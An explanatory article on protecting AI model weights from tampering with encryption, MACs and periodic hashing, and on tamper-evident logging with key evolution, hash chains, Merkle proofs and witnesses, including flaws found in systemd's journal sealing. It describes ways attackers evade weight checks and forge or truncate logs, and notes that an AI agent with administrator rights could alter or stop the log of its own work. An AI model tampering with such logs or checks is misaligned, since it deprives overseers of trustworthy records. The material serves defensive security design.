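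GuardNN and MGX, two accelerator designs from 2022, use this regularity. Because a language model reads its weights from memory in long runs, each tag can also cover more than a 64-byte line. An 8-byte tag adds only 1.6% to a 512-byte block, a size that the MGX paper also evaluated.

Integrity checks slow a chip of this kind more than encryption does. Encryption in CTR mode leaves the data the same length, and the chip can prepare the keystream while it waits for the memory. To check integrity, the chip must also fetch tags, and if it uses only checked data, it must wait for a whole block before using any of it. In *SILK*, Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated a chip reading the weights of a small language model with an 8-byte MAC on every 512 bytes. The MACs added 1.8% to the running time with the slowest memory tested and 7.5% with the fastest.

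### Tessera and SILK

Two designs from 2026 each solve only half of the problem. *Tessera* encrypts weights, and SILK authenticates them.

| | Tessera | SILK |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Detects changes | No | Yes |
| Size of each piece | 64 bytes | 256 bytes, with a full tag every 8 KiB |
| Slowdown | About 1.6% | 0.41% for one small model |
| Basis for the figure | Calculation from timings on existing chips | Hardware simulation |

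The two slowdowns come from different systems, so they don't show which approach is faster.

Tessera is a design for a chip that nobody has built yet. It puts a small encryption engine between the memory and the accelerator. The engine derives the keystream from the memory address, so it can start before the data arrives. On NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin, computing the keystream took 12.1 nanoseconds and reading the memory took 38.7. Only the final XOR adds time, about 2 clock cycles for every 128, which leaves 98.5% of the full speed.

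To detect tampering, the paper sketches a scheme with a message authentication code (MAC) for each 64-byte piece of data and a tree whose root stays in a secure part of the chip. Without counting the tree, 7-byte MACs like those in SGX would add about 11% to memory traffic, roughly seven times the overhead expected from encryption. Larger pieces would need fewer MACs, but Tessera uses 64-byte pieces so that the chip doesn't read a lot of unwanted data for small layers.

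SILK saves most of that traffic by hiding short checks in the weights themselves. It works with weights of 4 or 8 bits, whose lowest bit matters least. A 256-byte unit holds 512 weights of 4 bits and therefore 512 lowest bits. When the developer quantizes the model, the software flips some of these so that

Hz = c

where z is the string of lowest bits, H is a secret matrix of zeros and ones, and c is a 36-bit check computed with a secret key. Many strings satisfy the equation, and the software looks for one that does little harm to the model.

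Changing the weights would normally also change the check. SILK avoids this circular dependency by computing c from the unit's higher bits and the lowest bits of the previous unit, so the unit's new lowest bits affect only the next check. An ordinary 128-bit tag that covers everything follows after 32 units, or 8 KiB.

The chip can start to calculate before it has seen that tag. It waits until a unit and the one after it have both passed their short checks, and it lets no result leave the chip until the full tag matches. The design allows 64 failures before it locks the key, so the chance that an altered unit ever gets into the calculation is about

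65 / 2³⁶,

or one in a billion. To get a result out, the attacker would have to forge the 128-bit tag as well.

SILK added 0.41% to the running time when reading all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Using separate MACs for each 8 KiB and for each smaller block within it added 1.95% with 256-byte blocks and 1.19% with 512-byte blocks. A single tag for every 8 KiB added only 0.25%, but that version calculates with weights before checking them. All four figures are low, so a developer could reasonably choose ordinary MACs to keep the weights exactly as they were.

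SILK changes the model slightly, raising perplexity by less than 0.4% on average for the 4-bit models that Qi and colleagues describe. On the small model TinyLlama, flipping bits in fixed positions raised perplexity by 29.5%, compared with 0.07% for SILK's more careful choice of bits. SILK's checking circuits also take up about 28% more chip area than those for the separate MACs.

These results apply to small devices. The simulated chip read 4 bytes per clock cycle, or 2.4 GB per second at the 600 MHz that Qi and colleagues assume for the circuits. Spoczynski and Melara put the memory speed of high-end GPUs at up to 3 TB per second, about 1,250 times as fast. A data-centre GPU would need many of these checkers running in parallel, and nobody has measured the overhead of that.

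### Hashing the weights again

Developers can re-check weights by hashing them in place on the GPUs they already have. Gan and Ghodsi argue for checking models regularly, ideally before every use, because insiders can tamper with them too. They cite a ByteDance intern who sabotaged the company's models.

Hashing GPT2-XL, an 8.6 GB model, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. With the best speed-up from Sentry, a program that hashes on the GPU, it would take about a tenth of a second. Sentry's fastest method hashes each layer in place and needs only 54 MB of extra memory. A simpler method first copies the whole model into one block, which a busy GPU may not have room for.

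At Sentry's best speed, hashing 80 GB would take about 0.9 seconds. Spoczynski and Melara show a monitoring command that repeats the check every 30 seconds. Hashing that often would take 3% of the GPU's time. A GPU that could hash as fast as it reads its memory, at 3 TB per second, would need 27 milliseconds per check, or 0.1% of its time at the same interval.

Regular hashing works best against damage that stays. A bit that Rowhammer has flipped in the weights remains wrong until something rewrites it, so the next check should find it, on average 15 seconds after the flip. An attacker who can write freely could change the weights just after one check and restore them before the next. If the checks come at unpredictable times, a change that lasts 3 seconds has about a 10% chance of detection. An attacker who did this 20 times would be caught with a probability of

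1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

He might still have got what he wanted on the first try.

An attacker who controls the server's software could also defeat the check by reporting the expected hash without reading the weights. Sentry doesn't address this, because its threat model covers tampering before the weights reach the GPU and assumes that the user's own system is sound. Spoczynski and Melara would run the check inside a trusted environment that covers the main processor and the GPU. This would rely on TDX Connect, an Intel extension that they describe as upcoming.

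Another way to re-check a model is to run it on known inputs. Ponader and colleagues generate a test input for each layer from a stored random seed and compare part of the output with a saved value. The saved values take up much less space than the weights and can be kept in slower, safer storage. But the test has to be scheduled, and Ponader and colleagues recommend a different method for detecting errors instantly.

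### Looking for noise

Software can also look for scrambled data without any tag, as in Intel's test for patterns such as many equal bytes. The chance that at least ten of the 64 bytes in a random line are equal is less than

256 × C(64, 10) / 256¹⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹¹,

where C(64, 10) is the number of ways to choose ten bytes out of 64. Ten equal bytes are therefore good evidence that nobody has scrambled the line. Nine would already be too common for the one-in-two-billion setting that Kounavis and colleagues used.

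Quantized weights would rarely pass this part of the test, even when they are genuine. If 8-bit weights are spread over most of the 256 possible values, a line of 64 will seldom contain the same value ten times. Some of these lines may match Intel's other patterns. But the more efficiently a format uses its bits, the more its data resembles noise, so the method is least useful for the models in which scrambling is hardest to notice.

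Like any test for noise, it also misses single bits flipped under CTR and old weights that an attacker has put back, because neither change scrambles the data.

Kounavis and colleagues also state that their security level assumes a single detected failure exposes the attack. If the system retried without reporting the failure, an attacker making 1,000 attempts a second would expect to get one past the test in about 25 days.

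### When a check fails

A failed check should stop the altered weights from affecting anything outside the chip. SILK discards any results that depend on them, the sketch for Tessera would halt the transfer and raise a hardware fault, and Intel's TDX shuts down the virtual machine. If the weights are instead hashed every 30 seconds, the operator finds out later, so every answer since the last good check is suspect, and an AI agent may already have acted on some of them.

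The server should then stop using that copy and load a fresh one from the signed file, preferably on another machine. Repairing the damaged copy in place is quicker but may destroy the evidence. If the operator saves the altered memory first, engineers can compare it with the original to see what changed.

Most memory errors are accidents. Yitbarek and Austin cite a study of Facebook's servers in which most of the affected machines had at most nine correctable errors a month. The damage won't always show whether a fault was deliberate, because in memory encrypted with XTS, one faulty bit scrambles 16 bytes, just as one malicious change does. Finding an older version of the weights where the current one should be is much more suspicious, because an ordinary bit error can't produce it. Repeated failures on one machine also deserve an investigation, even if each looks like an accident.

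If the model stops when a check fails, anyone who can corrupt the memory can shut it down. SILK's lock after 64 failures makes this possible, and Qi and colleagues leave such attacks out of scope. For a chatbot, an outage is usually better than answers from altered weights. A robot may not be able to stop safely mid-movement, so it needs a second copy of the model or a simple fallback program.

The operator should treat a check that didn't run as a failed check, because otherwise an attacker could avoid detection by switching the check off. The server should also report each failure to another machine immediately, because someone who controls the server could delete any record stored on it.

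## How does tampering with logs differ?

An attacker can often do more with an encrypted log than with an encrypted weight file. Logs have a predictable format, so under CTR encryption he can turn one known character into another. He can also delete records, cut off the end of the log or put back yesterday's copy, and a MAC on each record detects none of this. To detect such tampering, a developer has to link the records to one another and keep proof of the latest one somewhere the attacker can't reach.

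### Predictable text

Many Linux machines keep their logs in the journal of systemd, the program that starts and supervises their services. In systemd's *Journal File Format*, a log entry is a set of fields, each with a name, an equals sign and a value, such as PRIORITY=6 for the entry's urgency.

Anyone can tell what a changed log entry means, whereas an attacker who changes one model weight usually can't tell what the model will do differently. For example, computers store the character 6 as 00110110 and the character 7 as 00110111. In a log encrypted with CTR, an attacker who flips the last of these bits in the ciphertext turns the 6 into a 7 and changes nothing else. The attacker has to know where the digit is but not which digit it is, because flipping the last bit of any digit gives another digit (0 becomes 1, and 9 becomes 8).

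Some features of the journal make tampering harder. It can compress its fields, and one wrong bit in compressed text usually garbles more than one character. It also stores a hash of each field, which in newer files depends on a random ID in the file's header. If the header is encrypted too, an attacker can't work out the right hash for an altered field. But systemd recommends checking these hashes mainly on network drives, where files can be inconsistent without any tampering. An attacker who breaks into the running machine can also read the ID.

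XTS takes away the precise edit. Any change to the ciphertext turns 16 characters into random bytes, and the chance that all 16 are printable characters is

(95/256)¹⁶ ≈ 1 in 8 million.

Anyone who looks at the raw file can therefore easily see the damage. But most people read logs through a program, and systemd's guidance is that programs reading the journal should skip corrupted data and show as much of the surrounding data as possible. That is good advice for a disk fault, but it also means that an attacker who only wants a record to disappear can corrupt it with nearly the same effect as deleting it.

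For this reason, blind corruption threatens logs more than it threatens weights. The attacker doesn't care what the 16 bytes become, just as the GnuPG attacker didn't care what the secret prime became. He still has to find the right record in a file he can't read, and he may leave a trace. The journal numbers its entries, so a skipped entry leaves a gap that somebody can find by checking the numbers.

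### Records that disappear

An attacker can delete a record from the middle of a log, delete the last hundred, swap two, or stop the logging program. If each record has its own MAC, every remaining record still has a valid tag.

Including each record's number in its tag reveals whether records have been reordered or removed from the middle of the log, as it does for the pieces of a weight file. It doesn't reveal whether records are missing from the end, because a log of 900 records that has lost its last 100 looks exactly like a log of 800. An attacker can remove the latest records without editing anything by restoring a copy he saved yesterday, in which every number and tag is correct. Restoring an old model is possible only if somebody stored one, whereas any growing log passes through thousands of shorter versions.

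A night without records may mean that nothing happened or that somebody switched off logging. A simple remedy is to write a record at fixed intervals, even when there is nothing to report. If the system writes one every minute, a quiet hour still has 60 records, and an hour with none needs an explanation.

### Keys that the machine erases

The machine that writes a log needs the MAC key for as long as it writes, so an intruder who takes over the machine also gets the key. If the key never changes, the intruder could rewrite the whole log, including the records of the break-in.

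Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described a way around this in 1997, which they called *forward integrity*. The machine regularly computes a new key from the current one, then erases the old one. The computation is one-way, so earlier keys can't be worked out from the current key.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, change the key after every record. If Aⱼ is the key for record j, the next key is

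Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

where H is a hash function. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key and can compute all the others when it checks the log. Suppose an intruder takes control just after the machine has written record 100 and erased A₁₀₀. He finds A₁₀₁ and can write record 101 and everything after it as he likes. To alter record 100 he would have to reverse the hash.

The scheme depends on old keys being deleted, which is hard to ensure, as Dörre and Ottenhues point out in *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*. A backup or virtual machine snapshot from last week may still contain last week's key, and anyone who obtains it can forge everything written since.

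How often the key changes also matters. Dörre and Ottenhues give 15 minutes as an example for systemd's journal, which would let an intruder rewrite up to 15 minutes of records from before he took control. Those may well include the records that show how he got in. Using a new key for every record shrinks that period to almost nothing, but only if the machine seals each record as soon as it arrives. Most logging systems queue records first so that the programs producing them don't have to wait. Dörre and Ottenhues cite work by Paccagnella and colleagues that made immediate sealing fast enough by separating it from the rest of the processing.

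The drawback of that design, compared with systemd's, is that an auditor has to verify the log from the very beginning. Its keys aren't tied to the clock, so if the auditor started partway through, an intruder could backdate records and seal them with a new key. Systemd ties each key to a period of time and uses a method by Marson and Poettering that lets the auditor go directly to the key for any period, so they can check last Tuesday's records without checking the whole year's.

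In all of these schemes, whoever holds the first key can forge the log as well as check it. Schneier and Kelsey therefore keep that key on the trusted machine. They encrypt each record under its own key, derived from Aⱼ. The trusted machine can give an outside reviewer the decryption keys for certain records, which lets the reviewer read those records but not produce valid tags for altered ones.

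### A chain of four records

Schneier and Kelsey also link the records in a *hash chain*. Leaving out the encryption, each record dⱼ gets a value

Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁, dⱼ)

that depends on the record and on the value before it, and so on every earlier record. The machine then computes its MAC from Yⱼ.

A toy hash shows the effect. Let H(y, d) be the remainder when (3y + d)² is divided by 101, start from Y₀ = 0, and let the four records be 4, 7, 2 and 5. The first value is 4² = 16. The second is 96, the remainder when (3 × 16 + 7)² = 3,025 is divided by 101. The third and fourth are 68 and 49.

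| What the attacker does | Records | Chain values |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4, 7, 2, 5 | 16, 96, 68, 49 |
| Changes the second record | 4, 8, 2, 5 | 16, 5, 87, 56 |
| Deletes the second record | 4, 2, 5 | 16, 76, 52 |
| Swaps the second and third | 4, 2, 7, 5 | 16, 76, 79, 85 |
| Deletes the last record | 4, 7, 2 | 16, 96, 68 |

An auditor who noted the last value, 49, when the log had four records will detect all four kinds of tampering. Without that note, the chain gives little protection, because anyone can compute its values without a key. The attacker can recalculate them after any change, and doesn't need to if he only deletes the last record.

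The changing keys make up for this. Suppose the intruder arrives after the fourth record, when the machine holds only A₅. If he changes the second record, he needs new tags for the second, third and fourth, but the machine has erased the keys for all three. He can delete the fourth record and leave three with genuine tags, but he can't replace it, because tagging a new fourth record requires A₄.

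The log would then stop at record three. Schneier and Kelsey require a closing record, after which the logging machine erases its last key, so the trusted machine can distinguish a finished log from one that breaks off. An exchange of messages at the start prevents an intruder from deleting the entire file and pretending it never existed, though he can still claim that the machine crashed. The trusted machine can detect that records are missing but can't recover their contents.

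### Proofs that a log only grew

Forward integrity assumes that the machine was honest until somebody broke into it. It doesn't protect against a log keeper who was dishonest from the start, because they can save the old keys instead of erasing them. A regulator or customer checking an AI developer's own records faces this problem, because the developer keeps the log.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) treats the log keeper as completely untrusted. After each new event, the keeper must sign the root of a Merkle tree, which serves as a commitment to the whole log so far. Auditors can then ask for a *membership proof*, which shows that a given event is in the log, or an *incremental proof*, which shows that a newer log contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same place.

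The second kind is easy to follow with four records whose hashes are h₁ to h₄. When the log has two records, its root is R₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂). When it has four, the root is

R₄ = H(R₂ ‖ g), where g = H(h₃ ‖ h₄).

An auditor who kept R₂ asks the keeper for one hash, g, computes H(R₂ ‖ g) and compares the result with R₄. If they match, the first two records haven't changed. The auditor doesn't need to see any of the four records to check this. If the older log doesn't fill a whole branch of the tree, the proof takes a few more hashes.

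A plain hash chain can support the same claims, but the auditor has to go through every value in between. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach report that proving a randomly chosen event is present takes 800 MB of data with a chain and 3 KB with their tree. Their prototype added 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware computed the signatures.

Organisations also have to delete some log entries. AI developers' logs, for example, can contain users' conversations, which a developer may have promised to erase after a time. A hash tree can store labels alongside its hashes, such as the date or type of the events below each point. The log's keeper can then delete events that meet an agreed rule and prove that he deleted no others.

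The proofs can reveal tampering only if somebody asks for them. If a log keeper knows that nobody will ever check a certain event, he can alter it without being caught, and Crosby and Wallach conclude that such a log isn't tamper-evident. They want every commitment to reach at least one honest auditor, though not every auditor has to check every commitment.

### Witnesses

A dishonest keeper can also maintain two logs, sign both, and show one to the regulator and the other to everybody else. Each log only grows, so each passes its incremental proofs.

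The two audiences can detect the fraud by comparing the commitments they were given. Each signed commitment includes the number of the latest event, so two different roots with the same number are evidence the keeper can't explain away. Crosby and Wallach therefore have the people who submit events pass each commitment to auditors immediately, and the auditors exchange them. Publishing the commitments where everyone sees the same copy would also work.

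The best-known system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs for the certificates that authenticate websites. A log that receives a certificate returns a signed promise to include it within a fixed maximum delay. Site owners can then search the logs for certificates they never requested. The delay makes the logs practical to run, but it also allows a certificate to be used before anyone can find it there.

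Comparing roots after the fact can be slow, so some designs appoint *witnesses*. A witness stores the last root it saw, checks the proof that the new log extends the old one, and countersigns the new root if the proof is valid. Readers accept a root only if at least k of the n witnesses have signed it, so a keeper who wants two conflicting roots accepted needs at least 2k − n witnesses to sign both. With five witnesses and four required signatures, at least three witnesses would have to be dishonest or careless.

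Schneier and Kelsey suggest a similar scheme for machines in the same organisation, in which two machines record the current values of each other's hash chains in their own logs. An intruder who wants to rewrite past entries on one machine then has to tamper with the other as well. This adds little overhead, but an administrator with access to both machines could defeat it. Records held by outside witnesses are harder for a developer's own staff to alter.

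A developer can use outside witnesses without revealing its log, because they receive only the roots and a few other hashes. But if the predictable format leaves only a few possibilities for a record, an outsider who sees its hash can hash each one and find the match. Adding a random value to each record before hashing it prevents this.

### What went wrong in systemd's journal

Systemd offers forward integrity under the name *sealing*. The administrator keeps a verification key on another machine, and the journal regularly adds a tag and moves on to its next key. An administrator who suspects a break-in copies the journal to the other machine and checks it there. Although the cryptography has a proof of security, Dörre and Ottenhues showed in 2023 that an intruder could still change past entries undetected.

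The worst flaw was that the checking program didn't detect old entries sealed with a new key, though it did detect new entries sealed with an old one. An intruder finds the current key on the machine, so he could change any past entry, seal it again with that key and pass the check. Dörre and Ottenhues built software that did this, ran the journal with a simulated clock, and confirmed that the altered journal passed the check and displayed different contents.

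Two other flaws let an intruder remove or hide entries. When a sealing period passed without any entries, the journal changed its key but wrote no tag, so an intruder could cut off the most recent periods and make it look as if nothing had been logged in them. The journal also added an extra tag whenever the logging program shut down in the middle of a period, which gave the intruder more places to cut. The last flaw was in the indexes that make searching fast, which the tags don't cover. An intruder could edit an index to hide entries from anyone searching for a particular service, although the entries still appeared in the full log.

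The displayed time was also unreliable. By default, the journal shows the time the sending program supplied, if it supplied one, but the check uses the time when the journal processed the entry.

Dörre and Ottenhues argue that these problems came from a gap between the mathematical model and what people expect of a log, rather than from simple programming mistakes. The hash and the MAC were not at fault. The model guaranteed that nobody could forge a tag for an earlier period, but it did not cover which entries belonged to which period. The journal's manual mentioned only protection from "unnoticed alteration", which leaves open whether deleting entries counts. In a message on a Fedora developers' list, *are you using journalctl FSS consistency checks?*, one poster expected sealing to prevent unnoticed modification but probably not deletion. Dörre and Ottenhues think a user can reasonably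 expect both, which seems right, since intruders routinely clean up logs to hide their traces.

They reported the flaws to systemd's security contact in January 2023. In March they received a reply denying that any was a security vulnerability, and the correspondence ended a few days later. That position is hard to defend for the forgery flaw, because the only reason to use sealing is to prevent such changes after a break-in.

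Systemd later changed its journal to seal exactly once per period and to mark new files so that programs can tell them from old ones, according to the preliminary release notes for version 255. This matches what Dörre and Ottenhues had recommended to prevent truncation. It is less clear whether the forgery flaw has been fixed. Debian's *CVE-2023-31439*, an entry in that Linux distribution's list of security flaws, still marks systemd 262 as vulnerable and notes that systemd's developers dispute the finding. However, CIRCL's *CVE-2023-31439*, another record of the same flaw, links to a proposed change in systemd's code, so Debian's entry may be out of date. To fix the flaw, the checking program only has to confirm that each entry's time falls within the period of the key that sealed it, and existing journals stay valid.

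Few people seem to have been affected, because few used the feature. In 2022 Fedora removed sealing from its version of systemd. Jędrzejewski-Szmek (2022), in *Drop forward-secure-sealing code from sd-journal and tools*, says he had asked Fedora's developers who used it and got one reply, from somebody who had tried it once. A year later, in *deprecating Forward-Secure Sealing (FSS) in the journal*, he asked systemd's developers and users the same question, with the aim of removing the code altogether. An AI developer that wants sealed logs should check that its Linux distribution still includes the feature, and test it by altering a copy of a log and seeing whether verification fails.

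### Logs at an AI developer

Banerjee and Aarne list tamper-proof logging among the requirements for secure AI infrastructure, alongside access controls and insider-threat programmes. Tamper-evident logging would be a more realistic aim because, as Schneier and Kelsey note, cryptography can't stop anyone from deleting a file. Preventing that requires write-once hardware or a paper printout.

In a scenario from Banerjee and Aarne's report, foreign intelligence officers poison the training data of a coding agent, and the developer finds out nine months after release. By then the agent has written nearly all new code in the economy, and companies have to treat everything updated in those months as compromised because they can't tell which code is sound. A record of which model wrote which change would narrow the search for compromised code, as long as the attackers couldn't have edited the record.

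Data centres have fast, permanent network connections, unlike the machines that Schneier and Kelsey had in mind, such as electronic wallets that contact a bank only occasionally. Schneier and Kelsey say the problem doesn't arise if a reliable link to a trusted machine is always available, because each record can leave the untrusted machine as soon as it exists. Sending records to a trusted machine immediately is the obvious first measure for most of an AI developer's logs. Chains, trees and witnesses then guard against tampering by whoever administers the receiving machine.

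Forward integrity is poorly suited to AI agents in particular. It protects records written before a break-in, but an agent with administrator rights on the machine that logs its work has that access from the first record. It could alter or stop the log at any time. Its work therefore has to be recorded where the agent can't tamper with the log, for example in the service that passes its commands to other systems.

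The computation and storage required are unlikely to be an obstacle. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 10,500 events per second on a single core, with the signatures computed elsewhere. That is just enough for ten thousand agents that each produce one event per second. For training records, hashes take up far less space than full copies of the weights. Suppose a run has a million steps and the model takes up 805 GB, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Keeping the weights from every step, as Banerjee and Aarne would ideally like, would take 805 million GB, while keeping a 32-byte hash for each step would take 32 MB in total. A hash can't restore the weights, but it is enough to check an exact rerun of a step.

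Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It doesn't require that anyone be able to detect changes to the records. The companies that supply and use these systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the logs must include certain details, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. The Act also requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to alter their use or output, and a strict regulator might apply that requirement to logs.

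A company that shortened a log would break the duty to keep it, but an inspector who saw only the shortened version might not be able to tell. The Act's documentation rules require logs of pre-release tests, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. They don't specify a cryptographic signature or a hash of the tested weights.

### Entries that were false from the start

These methods protect a record only after it is written. An intruder who controls a machine can make it write any record he wants, with valid tags. Crosby and Wallach likewise accept that a malicious participant can submit rubbish, and promise only that nobody can later hide or change it unnoticed. If an engineer enters a made-up test result, the chain preserves it. The chain also has no record of any agent action that the logging program doesn't cover.

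A developer can reduce this risk by having two systems record the same event independently. Suppose the key service logs every time it releases the key to a model's weights, and each server logs every time it loads them. If a server loads a model without recording it, the key service's log will show a release with no matching load. An intruder would have to control both systems before the event to keep it out of both logs. A false test result is harder to catch this way because often only one program ran the test.
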